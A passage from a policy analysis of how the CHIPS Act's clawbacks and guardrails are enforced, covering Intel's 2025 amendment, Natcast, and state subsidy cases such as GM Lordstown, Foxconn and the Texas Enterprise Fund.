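The statute sounds stricter than the agreements. It orders progressive recovery from a company that misses its target dates, whereas GAO reports that under the agreements Commerce "may demand" the money. Commerce appears to treat the clawback date as the statutory target, which gives companies considerable leeway. Congress also didn't define "progressively", so a contract might, for example, let Commerce recover a tenth of the award for each quarter of delay, or nothing for the first year and half the award after that.

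Commerce must tell Congress about the clawback terms in every award, and about any waiver within 15 days of granting it. If Commerce and a company agree to move a project's dates, no waiver is needed, so Commerce may not have to report the change. The company that postponed two of its projects by two years told GAO it did so to add a third project, at a different site, that could start production sooner. That may well have been a good deal for the government, since the country gets some chips earlier.

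The milestones have worked well so far. By April 2026, eleven recipients had completed 24 milestones, all by their due dates and about half by their anticipated dates. Another 125 were in progress, and nine milestones had passed their anticipated dates. These figures exclude Intel, whose remaining milestones Commerce removed in August 2025. They also mainly cover the early stages of projects that run until 2033, so few companies have come near a clawback date.

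### The tax credit has its own clawback

The government can also take back a tax credit for chip factories that it allowed in an earlier year. Tax lawyers call this "recapture". The Treasury regulates the credit. Orrick's *CHIPS Act* (2022), a law firm's guide for companies, described the restrictions on claimants as generally similar to the Expansion Clawback but not identical. A significant transaction that materially expands chipmaking in a country of concern also triggers recapture.

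The ten-year period starts when the subsidised property enters service, so a company that opens several factories has a separate period for each. If it claims the credit for factories that open in 2026, 2028 and 2031, it has to avoid forbidden expansions until 2041.

For many companies the credit is worth more than the grant. The median grant is 14.2 percent of capital spending, which would be $1.42 billion for a $10 billion factory. If all the spending qualified, the credit on the same factory would be $2.5 billion at the original rate and $3.5 billion at the current one. Having to repay the whole credit would cost the company about twice as much as losing the grant, which makes the Treasury at least as important an enforcer as Commerce.

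NIST reported that Commerce and the Treasury had aligned their definitions as far as the law allowed, but some differences remain because Congress wrote separate provisions, including for legacy chips. One commenter proposed a single tribunal, with staff from both departments, to judge suspected breaches. NIST promised only to consider the idea. Without such a body, a company could face two reviews of the same plant, and a mitigation agreement with Commerce wouldn't necessarily protect its tax credit. A careful company would want both departments to approve any project that might count as a breach before starting it.

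### How would Commerce learn of a breach?

In most cases Commerce would depend on the company to report its own plans. NIST assumed that it would receive at most ten notices a year, each taking the company two hours to prepare and four government employees 20 hours each to review. It estimated that reviewing these notices would cost the government about $110,000 a year, for a programme that has awarded more than $31 billion. NIST expected the search for unreported expansions to be cheap as well. It thought it "unlikely that such expansions would go unnoticed", because the trade press follows investment in chip plants closely and a new plant needs costly equipment and several years of work.

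This assumption is reasonable for a new factory. A multibillion-dollar plant is hard to hide, and the years of construction would give Commerce time to complete a seven-month review before the plant made many chips. The assumption is less convincing for an extension close to the limit. At a plant with a recorded capacity of 1,200,000 wafers a year, the difference between a lawful 5 percent expansion and a forbidden 6 percent expansion is 12,000 wafers a year. A journalist can report that the owner is adding a cleanroom, but only the owner's records would show whether the added capacity exceeds the limit.

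Commerce has a right to those records because a company must agree to supply them as a condition of its award, but Commerce has to know that there is something to ask about. The company must also keep records of any material expansion in a country of concern for at least seven years after the transaction. NIST's draft would have required records of every significant transaction, but NIST narrowed the requirement after companies complained of the burden.

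#### Tracing chips to their final users

The evidence is weakest for the exception that allows new legacy plants to serve the local market. A company that relies on it must document where the final products "are to be used or consumed", including the host country's expected share of capacity or sales revenue. The company makes this forecast before the plant has sold anything. The rule doesn't require a later report on where the chips went, although Commerce can request records or write a reporting duty into the agreement.

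Suppose a company forecasts that 90 percent of a plant's output will end up in products used in China. Three years later, demand outside China rises and the share falls to 70 percent. The company might not know, and Commerce would be even less likely to know. Chipmakers have complained that they often can't trace their products, which is also a reason to doubt any figures they submit under the 85 percent test.

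#### Detecting shared technology

Joint research is hard to detect because it doesn't produce a new building that would show up in photographs. The award agreement lists existing projects, which gives Commerce a baseline, but Commerce has to rely on tips, intelligence or the company's own disclosures to find new work.

Other agencies can help find breaches. Commerce officials told GAO that they had worked with Department of Justice programmes to monitor recipients and projects for national-security threats. Some award agreements also encourage companies to build a relationship with the FBI and join programmes in which it exchanges intelligence with private firms. These channels are better suited to detecting espionage against a company than a deal that the company wants to keep secret.

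#### What have auditors found?

GAO has also audited how Commerce and other agencies guard large award programmes against fraud. According to MeriTalk, a news outlet that covers government technology, the auditors found that Commerce had put the CHIPS Program Office in charge of managing fraud risk but had left gaps in the work:

- Commerce relied mainly on risk documents from before the awards and kept no documented fraud-risk profile specific to the programme.
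- It had no documented procedures for monitoring whether its controls continued to work.
- It had not assessed whether the programme needed recovery audits, which look for overpayments after the money has gone out. White House budget guidance tells agencies to consider them for any programme that spends $1 million or more a year.

This suggests that the office puts more effort into checking companies before it pays them than afterwards, though it doesn't prove that Commerce has missed a forbidden expansion, which is a different problem from fraud or overpayment. Of 24 milestone payments that GAO reviewed, 18 matched the amounts in the agreements, five were lower by an average of $15.4 million, and one was $9 million higher. Commerce made some of these adjustments because a company's costs had differed from the forecast, so its staff do seem to examine claims before they pay. But the national-security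 conditions need strong checks after payment, because they continue for years after the last one.

The U.S. Code requires Commerce's Inspector General, the department's internal watchdog, to audit the programme within four years of the first payment. Commerce made its first final award in September 2024, so the deadline can't fall before September 2028. Three of the audit's six questions concern enforcement of the expansion ban: whether the notice process gave companies enough guidance about violations, whether Commerce told Congress of violations in time, and whether it looked closely enough at companies that used the exceptions. GAO must also review the programme every two years, but the subjects it must cover include neither clawback. The Inspector General's list doesn't mention the Technology Clawback either, although its breaches are the hardest for an outsider to detect.

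## What became of the conditions after the awards were signed?

Commerce doesn't appear to have used either national-security clawback against any recipient. As of July 2026, the Congressional Research Service had found no manufacturing award that the government had publicly rescinded or reduced. But the administration that took office in January 2025 renegotiated many of the agreements, and it released Intel from almost all of its obligations except the guardrails.

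The lack of a public enforcement case doesn't prove that companies are obeying the guardrails, since Commerce can settle privately. Most recipients signed between November 2024 and January 2025, and a chip plant takes years to build, so few could have completed a large forbidden expansion by now. GAO's 2026 audit covered milestones, payments and amendments but didn't examine compliance with the guardrails. Until Commerce brings a public case, companies can't know how strictly it will read terms such as "significant transaction".

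### Did Intel break the ban in Chengdu?

Intel provided the closest thing to a public test of the conditions. On 28 October 2024 it announced an expansion of its plant in Chengdu, China, where it packages and tests chips. According to Xinhua's *Intel unveils additional investment in China to boost local supply chain* (2024), Intel was investing another $300 million, mainly to package and test server chips for Chinese customers. Silicon UK's *Intel Invests $300m To Expand China Chip Processing Plant* reported that the plant already handled more than half of Intel's laptop processors worldwide.

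Packaging counts as chip manufacturing under NIST's rule, so the ban could in principle apply. But the ban starts only with a company's final award, as the law firm Crowell & Moring (2023) explained. Intel had signed preliminary terms by 20 March 2024 and signed the award agreement on 25 November, four weeks after the Chengdu announcement. Local media reported in October that construction had already begun.

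The expansion therefore probably fell outside the ban, although Intel may still have been sending money to Chengdu or hiring builders after 25 November. It also depends on which capacity Commerce recorded in the agreement. Intel could finish the work if Commerce recorded the planned capacity, but if it recorded the capacity before the expansion, finishing could have been a breach unless the plant used only the older packaging methods that count as legacy. Press accounts of the expansion don't give the recorded figure.

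*Exclusive-Trump prepares to change US CHIPS Act conditions, sources say* (Stone, Potkin and Lee, 2025) cited a source who described frustration in the White House with companies that had accepted subsidies and then announced large expansions abroad, including in China. The article gave Intel's expansion in Chengdu as an example, but added that the law allowed some investment in China. TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix, which also hold large awards, have major plants there. There is no public sign that Commerce reviewed the Chengdu expansion or penalised Intel for it, and ten months after Intel announced it, Commerce paid the company the rest of its award.

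Even if Intel did nothing wrong, the design left an eight-month gap in which Intel knew it would probably receive billions of dollars but wasn't yet subject to the ban. Commerce could have refused to sign the award or insisted on a low capacity figure during that time, but both steps were discretionary. Congress could have started the ban when the preliminary terms were signed, but that would have been hard on companies that then wait years for an award or never get one.

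### What had Intel agreed to in 2024?

Intel's *Direct Funding Agreement* (2024) offered the company up to $7.865 billion for six projects in Arizona, New Mexico, Ohio and Oregon and for training workers. Commerce could claw money back in five situations:

- Intel failed to complete a project by its clawback date.
- Intel or a related company broke the ban on joint research and technology licensing.
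- Intel or a member of its affiliated group broke the ban on expansion.
- Intel broke its commitments about the authorised purpose of a project.
- Intel sold equipment or other property bought with the award and didn't reinvest the proceeds or pay the government its share.

If Intel finished a factory late, the agreement let Commerce decide most of the repayment schedule. Commerce could consider how late the factory would be, how much it was already producing and whether a weak market had caused the delay. The agreement also capped the penalty for short delays. Suppose Commerce had paid $1 billion for the Ohio factory and Intel missed the clawback date. Commerce could recover at most $200 million, or 20 percent, if it expected Intel to finish within a year, and up to the full $1 billion if it expected a longer delay.

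The agreement let Commerce enforce the guardrails by asking a court to order Intel to comply, as well as by demanding repayment. Without the threat of a court order, a company might decide that a profitable expansion was worth repaying the money. For other conditions, Intel could settle a clawback by returning the money, unless it had caused the breach in order to use that option or Commerce had already begun dispute proceedings.

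Profit sharing covered Intel's projects in Arizona, New Mexico and Ohio, though Intel would owe at most 75 percent of what it had received for a project. Intel also accepted limits on selling its foundry, which makes chips for Intel and other companies. Tech Monitor reported that Intel had to keep at least 50.1 percent of the foundry if it became a separate private company. If the foundry went public, Intel couldn't sell more than 35 percent to any one shareholder unless Intel remained the largest shareholder. If Intel broke the limits on control, Commerce could demand back some or all of the award.

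### What did the August 2025 amendment change?

On 22 August 2025, Intel and Commerce agreed to exchange the unpaid part of the award for shares. They signed the amendment five days later, and it is included in Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), a filing with the American securities regulator. Intel had received about $2.2 billion by then. Commerce released the remaining $5.695 billion without waiting for the milestones.

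In return, Intel issued 274.6 million shares to Commerce and placed another 158.7 million in escrow with a third party, which releases them to Commerce as the government pays Intel about $3.2 billion under Secure Enclave, the separate defence programme. Together the shares made up 9.9 percent of Intel, and GAO valued them at $8.9 billion at the time. Commerce also received a warrant, a right to buy more shares at a fixed price in certain circumstances.

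The amendment then removed most of Intel's duties. It deleted the milestone schedule, the profit sharing, the reporting requirements, the detailed workforce rules and nearly all of Intel's promises about how it would run the projects. Intel may also move money between projects as long as none receives more than $3 billion, so it could spend Ohio's $1.5 billion in Arizona.

Intel's amended CHIPS Act deal keeps the entire guardrail annex "in full force and effect", along with the related remedies, and Intel told investors that a breach could still mean repaying some or all of the money. Some press summaries claimed that the deal removed Intel's clawbacks, which is wrong about the guardrails. Singh and Shepardson's *Intel amends CHIPS Act deal with US Commerce Department* correctly reported that limits on expansion in certain countries remained.

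It is less clear whether Commerce can still ask a court to enforce the guardrails. The amendment keeps all the remedies "related to" the guardrail annex, which probably include a court order. But Commerce's right to seek that order was tied to a separate clause in which Intel promised to obey the annex. The amendment deleted that clause, so Intel could argue that Commerce no longer has the right.

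#### How can an unfinished factory be complete?

The project-completion clawback also survived, but only formally. The amendment keeps the original clawback dates and Commerce's right to recover money if Intel misses them, but a project no longer has to reach the stage of construction or production set out in the 2024 agreement to count as complete. Instead, all six projects count as complete once Intel has spent a total of $7.865 billion on eligible costs across them.

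Intel certified in August 2025 that it had already spent that much. According to GAO, Commerce therefore considered every Intel project complete when it amended the award. One of those projects is the Ohio factory, which Intel had said in February 2025 would open in 2030 instead of 2026. In July 2025 Intel repeated that it might cancel the factory if it couldn't find more customers. As of June 2026 Intel was still building it. If Intel stopped construction, Commerce couldn't use the completion clawback to recover any money, because the factory already counts as complete under the contract.

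The new definition seems to have ended two other duties. Under the amendment, Intel defaults if it comes under the control of a foreign entity of concern or neglects the worker and community commitments that the CHIPS Act requires, but only during the "period of performance". That period now ends when the projects are complete. On a literal reading, it ended as soon as the amendment took effect. Intel's summary for investors lists the restriction on foreign control among those that remain and doesn't mention this problem.

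#### Which conditions survived?

Commerce and Intel had agreed to release the company from its obligations "to the maximum extent permissible" under the law. The obligations that the amendment kept are therefore probably the ones they believed they could not remove by contract.

| Condition | Where it came from | After August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| No material expansion in countries of concern | Statute, with details in NIST's rule | In force |
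| No sensitive joint research or licensing with foreign entities of concern | Statute, with details in NIST's rule and the contract | In force |
| No award money for buybacks or dividends | Statute | In force |
| Completion by a set date | Statute, but the contract set the date and defined completion | In force on paper, already satisfied |
| Worker and community commitments | Statute, with details in the contract | Apparently expired |
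| Milestones, profit sharing and progress reports | Contract | Deleted |
| Limits on selling the foundry | Contract | Mostly deleted; Commerce has a warrant instead |

Terms that existed only in the contract were dropped or replaced. The statutory conditions all remain in the text, but those that relied on the contract for their content lost most of their force. For example, Congress required completion dates and a penalty for missing them, but it left the contract to specify what the company had to complete, and the government and the company later changed those specifications.

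The Intel case only partly supports the conclusion that a condition is safe if Congress writes its substance into the statute. The administration had no obvious wish to drop the guardrails, since it was unhappy that recipients were expanding in China at all. The statutory conditions it cared less about, such as the worker and community commitments, became empty. A better test would be a detailed statutory condition that both the Secretary and the company wanted to remove, and the Intel amendment doesn't provide one.

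The deal may also not be final. The Congressional Research Service noted that Intel, in a filing that August, warned investors that the courts, Congress or the administration could later void its arrangements with the government. Someone might argue that a factory without a roof isn't complete in the sense Congress intended. But only someone with standing could bring that argument to court, and neither Commerce nor Intel has a reason to.

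### What does the government's stake in Intel do?

The warrant allows the government to buy up to 240.5 million more Intel shares, about 5 percent of the company, at $20 each. According to the Congressional Research Service, the government may use it if Intel's ownership of its foundry business falls below 51 percent. Intel's finance chief, David Zinsner, described the government's stake as an incentive for the company to keep control of the foundry.

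The warrant partly replaces the old limits on selling the foundry, but with a different penalty. Under the 2024 agreement, Commerce could have demanded its money back, whereas the warrant lets it buy shares cheaply, at the expense of Intel's other shareholders. At the July 2026 price of $102.99, the government could pay $4.8 billion for shares worth about $24.8 billion, a gain of $20 billion, which is more than twice the whole award.

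The warrant's penalty grows with the company's value, whereas a clawback recovers a fixed sum, usually without interest for the years before the finding. The penalty is also easier to collect, because the government doesn't have to get cash from a company that may be short of it. But the warrant stops being a deterrent if the share price falls below $20, and Intel would be most tempted to sell its foundry when it was struggling. The warrant also wouldn't give Commerce anything if Intel built a forbidden plant in China.

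Owning shares could make Commerce more reluctant to enforce the guardrails. The government's stake, including the shares in escrow, was worth about $44.6 billion in July 2026. If Commerce demanded the full $7.865 billion back and the news lowered Intel's share price by 18 percent, the government would lose about as much on its shares as it recovered. That loss would be awkward for a Secretary who had presented the stake as a triumph for taxpayers, though one who cared mainly about national security might accept it.

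The government received Intel shares in exchange for money it had mostly promised to give away, and the shares' value rose fivefold in less than a year. But the government gave up most of its say over whether Intel builds the factories, even though the award was meant to get them built. Intel no longer has to report its progress on the original milestones. Commerce also has no unpaid money left under this award to withhold, so if Intel broke the guardrails, Commerce would have to recover money already paid.

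### How did other recipients fare?

Intel's amendment was the most drastic of many. In early 2025 the White House began reviewing terms that the previous administration had added to the contracts, including requirements on union labour and childcare. A spokesperson for GlobalWafers, a Taiwanese recipient, told Stone and colleagues that in all direct funding agreements, the CHIPS Program Office was reviewing conditions that didn't fit the president's executive orders and policies.

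GAO's account of the 14 agreements that Commerce had amended by April 2026 mentions no change to the national-security clawbacks. The changes included:

- *Workforce terms.* Nine recipients changed the terms of their funded training and support for workers. Some amendments removed childcare requirements, and some let the company move money between activities.
- *Deadlines.* Two recipients changed their milestone schedules. One was the company that pushed back two projects, along with their clawback dates. The other moved only the expected dates of some intermediate steps, so its due dates and clawback date stayed the same.
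- *Ownership.* A second company besides Intel gave Commerce a warrant. GAO didn't name it.
- *Profit sharing.* Commerce dropped profit sharing for two projects and revised it for a third. These figures seem to exclude Intel, whose profit sharing covered projects in three states.

Commerce also wanted more private investment for each dollar of public money. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told senators that an award of "4% or less" of a project's value seemed more appropriate. Very few awards were that small. TSMC and Micron got below 4 percent by promising to invest more, and Micron received an extra $275 million in the process. As of July 2026, no recipient had publicly given up part of its award to reach the target.

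Commerce has begun to ask for shares from the start when it makes new awards. USA Rare Earth, a mining and magnet company, gave the government shares worth $277 million in return for a grant of the same size, and warrants worth about $302 million for a loan of $1.3 billion. The guardrails apply to it as to any other recipient because they come from the statute, though a company that sells part of itself to the government may expect fewer conditions on how it behaves.

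The milestone system has continued to work for companies other than Intel, none of which had missed a due date by April 2026. Intel had received about 60 percent of the $13.1 billion that Commerce had paid out by then. The other recipients had received about $5.2 billion of their $23.3 billion, or 22 percent. If one of them breaks the guardrails, Commerce can still withhold that company's share of the remaining 78 percent.

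### Why did Commerce take back Natcast's money?

The largest recovery of CHIPS money so far was from Natcast, a nonprofit that hadn't broken a condition. Commerce had chosen it to run the National Semiconductor Technology Center, a research centre required by the CHIPS Act. Its agreements, signed between November 2023 and January 2025, were worth $7.4 billion, and the money came from the research budget, not the manufacturing budget. By early 2025 Natcast had registered 200 member companies and universities and was setting up research facilities.

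In August 2025 Commerce wrote to Natcast that its award was void. The Washington Examiner's *Lutnick announces $7.4 billion in cuts to Biden-era CHIPS funding dispenser* reported that the administration had "clawed back" the money, and quoted Lutnick calling Natcast a "slush fund". But the legal ground was how officials had created the organisation. The Government Corporation Control Act forbids agencies to set up a corporation that acts as an agency unless Congress has specifically authorised it. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the government on the law, concluded that Commerce had broken the Act by creating Natcast. The office had earlier advised that Natcast was lawful, but said it had since found errors in that reasoning.

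Commerce cancelled Natcast's award because it considered the award never to have been valid, so Natcast could have met every term and still lost the money. The case is therefore not evidence of whether Commerce would enforce the guardrails against a chipmaker. It does show that a recipient's rights under a signed agreement can depend on legal advice that the government later withdraws.

Natcast laid off its staff and closed in September 2025. Commerce recovered most of the money it had paid out, but not the $64.1 million that had already gone to third parties for leases and other costs. Natcast had been set up to run a government programme, so there was probably little to collect beyond the unspent money, whereas a large chipmaker that had spent its award would still have other assets to repay the government.

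Commerce has ended other research awards without alleging a breach. In December 2025 it terminated a $285 million award for a chip research institute "for convenience", a contract term that lets the government end an agreement without proving fault. Officials told GAO that the institute didn't match the administration's priorities. Another recipient, awarded $100 million to develop advanced packaging, received about $11.3 million for milestones it completed up to April 2025. It kept completing milestones until February 2026, but Commerce didn't pay for the later ones, and the recipient stopped work.

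## Have clawbacks worked in other subsidy and rescue programmes?

Commerce has not publicly used either of the CHIPS Act's national-security clawbacks, so evidence on whether clawbacks work has to come from other programmes. American states have used them for decades. In the 1980s and early 1990s, several cities and states sued companies that had accepted subsidies and then closed the subsidised plants. After those disputes, states began to write repayment terms into their deals, according to *Money-Back Guarantees for Taxpayers* (Mattera, Cafcas and colleagues, 2012), a survey by Good Jobs First, a nonprofit that tracks corporate subsidies.

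Clawbacks have had mixed results. Governments that try to recover the money usually get part of it back. But governments also often relax the promise before the company can break it, which leaves nothing to recover. Most of these deals pay for jobs, which are fairly easy to count. A government that struggles to enforce a promise to employ 500 people will probably find it harder to enforce a ban on sharing technology.

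### How often do companies miss their targets?

Companies met the job targets attached to only 63 percent of the state subsidies that Qingkai Dong, Aneesh Raghunandan and Shivaram Rajgopal studied, according to their summary, *When Do Firms Deliver on the Jobs They Promise in Return for State Aid?* (Duke University, 2022). The true rate is probably lower, because they could only examine subsidies whose results were available. Newspaper investigations collected by Mattera and colleagues found similar shortfalls. In Minnesota, a fifth of subsidised companies missed their hiring commitments between 2004 and 2009, and in Wisconsin about 40 percent of companies with completed job-credit contracts hired fewer people than promised.

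The scholars also found that companies with heavy debts were less likely to meet their targets, so the companies that owe refunds will often have trouble paying them.

Politics also affected the results. Companies that had donated to candidates for state office and received their subsidies in a re-election year were 13.7 to 15.8 percentage points less likely to meet their targets. Officials who gave a subsidy to help win an election are presumably reluctant to announce later that it failed.

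Companies have a reason besides clawbacks to keep their promises. Those that met their targets were more likely to receive further subsidies, especially from the same state.

### What can states do about a missed target?

Mattera and colleagues examined 238 of the largest state programmes, which together cost more than $11 billion a year:

- In 178 programmes, the state could penalise a company that fell short, for example by taking money back or cancelling future payments. In 84 of these, officials could choose not to apply the penalty, or the rules contained other exceptions.
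- Another 41 programmes paid companies only after they had met the requirements.
- The remaining 19 gave the state little or no recourse.

So only 94 programmes, or 39 percent, had a penalty without such weaknesses. Companies had to report their results in 215 programmes, but no agency verified the figures in 67 of those.

The survey describes the rules as they stood in 2012 and doesn't show how much money states recovered. The researchers had wanted to measure enforcement, but many agencies said they had no data or refused to share it. Some officials seemed to exaggerate how strict they were, while others played down their strictness to avoid scaring off business. The researchers instead scored each programme partly on whether it published its enforcement record, and only 14 programmes named the companies they had penalised and the amounts. Good Jobs First campaigns for clawbacks, so its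 grades reflect its view of a good programme, but its counts are based on laws and regulations that anyone can check.

### How much did Ohio recover from General Motors?

General Motors signed two tax-credit agreements with Ohio in 2008 for its car plant in Lordstown. One required the company to keep 3,700 jobs there through 2028. The other required 200 new jobs by 2010 and continued operation through 2037, according to a state press release reprinted by ECJ News. Some news reports give the final year as 2040. GM created more than 800 new jobs and received $60.3 million in credits. It closed the plant in October 2019.

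The breach was easy to prove because the plant had shut, so the dispute was over how much GM should repay. State officials recommended recovering the full amount, but GM asked the state to forgive "all, or a significant portion" of the debt, according to ProPublica's *Ohio just ordered GM to repay 28 million in tax breaks*. GM blamed falling demand for small cars and pointed to a $2.3 billion battery plant it was building in Lordstown with another company. These arguments were relevant because the agreements allowed the state to consider market conditions and GM's other operations in Ohio before making a final decision, as ProPublica's *GM closed the Lordstown auto plant* reported.

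Ohio's leaders disagreed in public about whether to seek a refund from GM. Governor Mike DeWine said at first that the state was "not actively pursuing" one and was looking for other ways for GM to invest in Ohio (The Business Journal, *Tax Authority Says GM Owes $28M for Violating Lordstown Agreement*). Attorney General Dave Yost filed a brief with the tax authority demanding full repayment (Ohio Attorney General's office, *Yost Demands General Motors Pay Back $60 Million*).

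In September 2020 the Ohio Tax Credit Authority ordered GM to repay $28 million, or 46 percent of the credits, and to spend $12 million on education, training, community programmes and infrastructure in the area, both by the end of 2022. GM accepted the terms, but the accounts of the settlement date from 2020 and don't show whether GM met them. LeRoy, who founded Good Jobs First, told ProPublica that it was the biggest clawback his group could point to in the country, though he thought Ohio should have pursued the full amount.

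The lower figure is arguably fair, because GM ran the plant for about half of the 20 years from 2009 to 2028 and a refund of about half is roughly proportionate to what it failed to deliver. But Ohio also needed GM's goodwill. At the same meeting, the authority granted the battery plant a new tax credit worth an estimated $13.8 million over 15 years in return for 1,000 jobs. If GM earns all of that credit, the state will net $14.2 million from the two decisions, less than a quarter of what it originally gave. However, the new credit pays for new jobs, so it would be unfair to count all of it as a discount on the refund.

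A Secretary of Commerce who wants a chipmaker to keep building in the United States has the same reason to settle as Ohio did.

#### Why did Dell repay more than Evergreen Solar?

Dell announced in October 2009 that it would close a computer plant in Winston-Salem, North Carolina, five years after state and local officials assembled a subsidy package worth up to about $280 million. The governor vowed to recover all the incentive money. According to Mattera and colleagues, Dell returned a $1.5 million state grant and about $26 million from local governments, but would not give back roughly $6 million in state tax credits for creating jobs. Dell thus repaid about 82 percent of those three sums. The state and local governments saved far more because much of the package consisted of tax credits that Dell would have earned over many years, so they had handed over only a fraction of the $280 million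 when the plant closed.

Massachusetts did much worse with Evergreen Solar, a solar panel maker. In January 2011 the company announced that it would close its subsidised factory because it couldn't compete with cheap Chinese producers. It had received $21 million in direct grants, of which the state expected to recoup only $3 million, or 14 percent.

The results probably differed for several reasons, including the wording of each deal and the finances of each company. Dell was still a large business after it closed one plant, but it kept the tax credits, so being able to repay was not enough to ensure repayment.

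### How did Wisconsin avoid paying Foxconn?

In November 2017 Wisconsin promised up to $2.85 billion in tax credits to Foxconn, a Taiwanese electronics manufacturer, for a display-panel factory. Foxconn was to invest $10 billion and create 13,000 jobs. The state paid nothing in advance. Each year the company had to report its jobs and investment, and the Wisconsin Economic Development Corporation (WEDC), which runs the programme, decided which credits it had earned.

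For 2019 the contract set a goal of 2,080 full-time jobs and a minimum of 520, below which Foxconn would get nothing. Foxconn reported at least 600. WPR, the state's public radio network, reported that WEDC counted 281 and found that the company had invested about $300 million, against a goal of more than $3.3 billion. In October 2020 WEDC (2020) wrote to Foxconn that it was ineligible for credits because it had not carried out the project, and the company had earned no credits for 2018 either.

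Foxconn would have passed the job test on its own figures. Its report might have gone unchallenged in a programme without independent checks, like the 67 in the Good Jobs First survey.

The two sides then replaced the contract. WEDC and Foxconn signed a much smaller deal in April 2021 and enlarged it in November 2025:

| | 2017 contract | 2021 contract | 2025 amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most the state would give in credits | $2.85 billion | $80 million | $96 million |
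| Jobs promised | 13,000 | 1,454 | 2,616 |
| Investment promised | $10 billion | $672 million | $1.2 billion |
| Credits per promised job | $219,000 | $55,000 | $37,000 |

In Wisconsin, the promised jobs fell by 89 percent in 2021 but the credits fell by 97 percent, so taxpayers would pay less for each job. The state had a strong bargaining position because it still held all the money. Commerce, by contrast, paid out the rest of Intel's award when it relaxed the terms.

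The new contract also favoured Foxconn in some ways, according to the Wisconsin Legislative Audit Bureau's *Electronics and Information Technology Manufacturing Zone Program* (2021). The old contract had required 1,820 jobs by 31 December 2020 for the company to earn any credits that year. The new one required only 481, and the parties signed it in April 2021, nearly four months after that date. It also offered up to $19.7 million in extra credits if Foxconn employed more than 1,163 people in 2024 and 2025. The reason given in the contract was that Foxconn had invested more than $200 million in 2018 and 2019 and earned no credits for it. Foxconn would still have to create the jobs, but the state was partly rewarding spending that had not qualified under the original terms.

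Foxconn has met the smaller promise reasonably well. By the end of 2024 it had created 1,242 jobs and invested nearly $717 million, which qualified it for $62.9 million in credits, according to WEDC (2025). The state can recover the incentives it has paid if Foxconn defaults (FOX6 News, *Foxconn deal with Wisconsin lowers tax breaks to $80 million*), but it hasn't had to use that clause.

#### What happened to the local guarantee?

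The village of Mount Pleasant, where Foxconn built, had to pay for infrastructure before it saw results, and it planned to recover the cost from taxes on the new development. Foxconn therefore guaranteed that the property would be worth at least $1.4 billion for tax purposes. If the assessed value falls short, the company pays the missing tax. The guarantee covers the 30-year life of the special tax district, and according to Racine County, Foxconn owes tax on the guaranteed minimum value whether or not it completes the project.

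Foxconn paid the village $14.3 million for the 2023 tax year and $15 million for 2024, according to *Foxconn Paid Mount Pleasant $15 Million Make-Up Fee in 2025* (Conquest-Ware, 2026). The village didn't have to prove a breach or decide whether a bad market excused the company, because the bill depended on how far the assessor's valuation of the land fell short.

Strictly speaking, this is a guarantee rather than a clawback, because Mount Pleasant is collecting tax it was promised, not recovering money it gave Foxconn. But a similar formula could work in a clawback. Ohio and GM argued for months over the size of a refund. If their 2008 agreements had set a fixed sum for each year of early closure, they would have had much less to argue about.

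### What did Texas change in private?

Wisconsin announced its new terms, but Texas often didn't announce its own. Since 2003 the Texas Enterprise Fund has given cash grants to companies that choose Texas over another state and promise to create jobs there. The state can delay payments, cancel a contract or demand repayment with interest, and it publishes an online list of the companies that have repaid money.

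The political scientists Jensen and Thrall requested the files on all 164 of the fund's contracts in November 2017. They found that 61 companies had made repayments, so Texas does use its clawbacks. They also found something that the state had not published. It had amended 56 of the contracts, and most of the 48 amendments that they obtained made the company's promise easier to keep:

- *A smaller target.* Lockheed Martin cut its promise from 800 jobs to 550, and its grant fell from $5.48 million to $4 million.
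- *More time.* Continental Automotive moved each of its annual targets back by two years, so its final deadline changed from 2016 to 2018.
- *A wider definition of a job.* Comerica, a bank, had received $3.5 million to move its headquarters to Dallas and create 200 jobs. An amendment let it count jobs at two subsidiaries, as well as up to 15 executives, including the chief executive, if they moved to Dallas or Houston.

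The state reduced one company's target a day before the deadline and signed another company's amendment on the day that company's first compliance report was due.

An amendment didn't always save a company from repayment. Of the 11 companies that lowered their job targets, nine also paid clawbacks, as did eight of the 13 that got more time. Many of these companies were probably struggling, asked for easier terms and then missed those too. The most common amendment changed the definition of a job, which is also the hardest change for an outsider to notice because the target number stays the same.

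Jensen and Thrall then studied when companies tried to keep their records secret. Texas law lets a company object when someone asks for its records, and companies objected for 45 of the 164 contracts. Companies with amended contracts were 15 to 24 percent more likely to object than the others. Those that had already paid a clawback were 12 to 15 percent less likely, perhaps because the public already knew that they had not met their commitments.

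This is suggestive evidence from one programme. The study began as a general look at the fund, without a hypothesis about secrecy. Its sample is small, and some results lose statistical significance with added controls. It also doesn't compare what companies owed with what they repaid, or check their actual employment. But the existence and content of the amendments don't depend on the statistics, and Michigan's published contracts contain many similar changes.

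The CHIPS awards have the same weakness. The public learned the details of Intel's amendment because US securities law requires listed companies to report such events, but GAO did not name most of the other companies whose terms changed. A looser definition of a "significant transaction" could reduce what a chipmaker has promised with little public notice, as the new definition of a job did for Comerica.

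### Did the government get its money back from Yellow?

Clawbacks are harder to enforce when a government rescues a failing company, because the company may have nothing left when it breaks its promises. In July 2020 the US Treasury lent $700 million to YRC Worldwide, a trucking company that later renamed itself Yellow. The loan was made under the CARES Act, a pandemic relief law that set aside $17 billion for businesses "critical to maintaining national security". The Treasury approved only 11 loans from that fund, and Yellow received 95 percent of the money lent.

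Congress had left the key phrase undefined, so the Treasury wrote its own definition. Congress adopted a narrower one in December 2020, five months after Yellow got its loan. SIGPR's *Audit of the U.S. Department of the Treasury's Process* (2023), by the special inspector general for pandemic spending, found other signs of haste. The Treasury made the first payment on 9 July 2020, five days before it finished its guide to assessing such loans. It also set no measurable goals for the programme, which made it hard to judge later whether the loan had worked.

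The loan's terms combined several kinds of protection:

- limits on executive and employee pay, share buybacks, dividends and job cuts, as the CARES Act required;
- shares equal to 29.6 percent of the company;
- a claim on the company's property if it failed to repay. The Treasury came first in line for anything Yellow bought with the loan and pledged as security, and third for what it already owned;
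- Treasury approval of the company's investment plans before it could use $400 million of the money.

By March 2023 Yellow had paid $54.8 million in interest but only $230 of the principal, in a single payment. Fortune's *Trucking giant Yellow files Chapter 11 bankruptcy owes US government 700 million* (2023) put the principal repaid at $230 million, which can't be right, because the balance had grown to $729.2 million. The company stopped operating in July 2023 and filed for bankruptcy in August. About 30,000 people lost their jobs.

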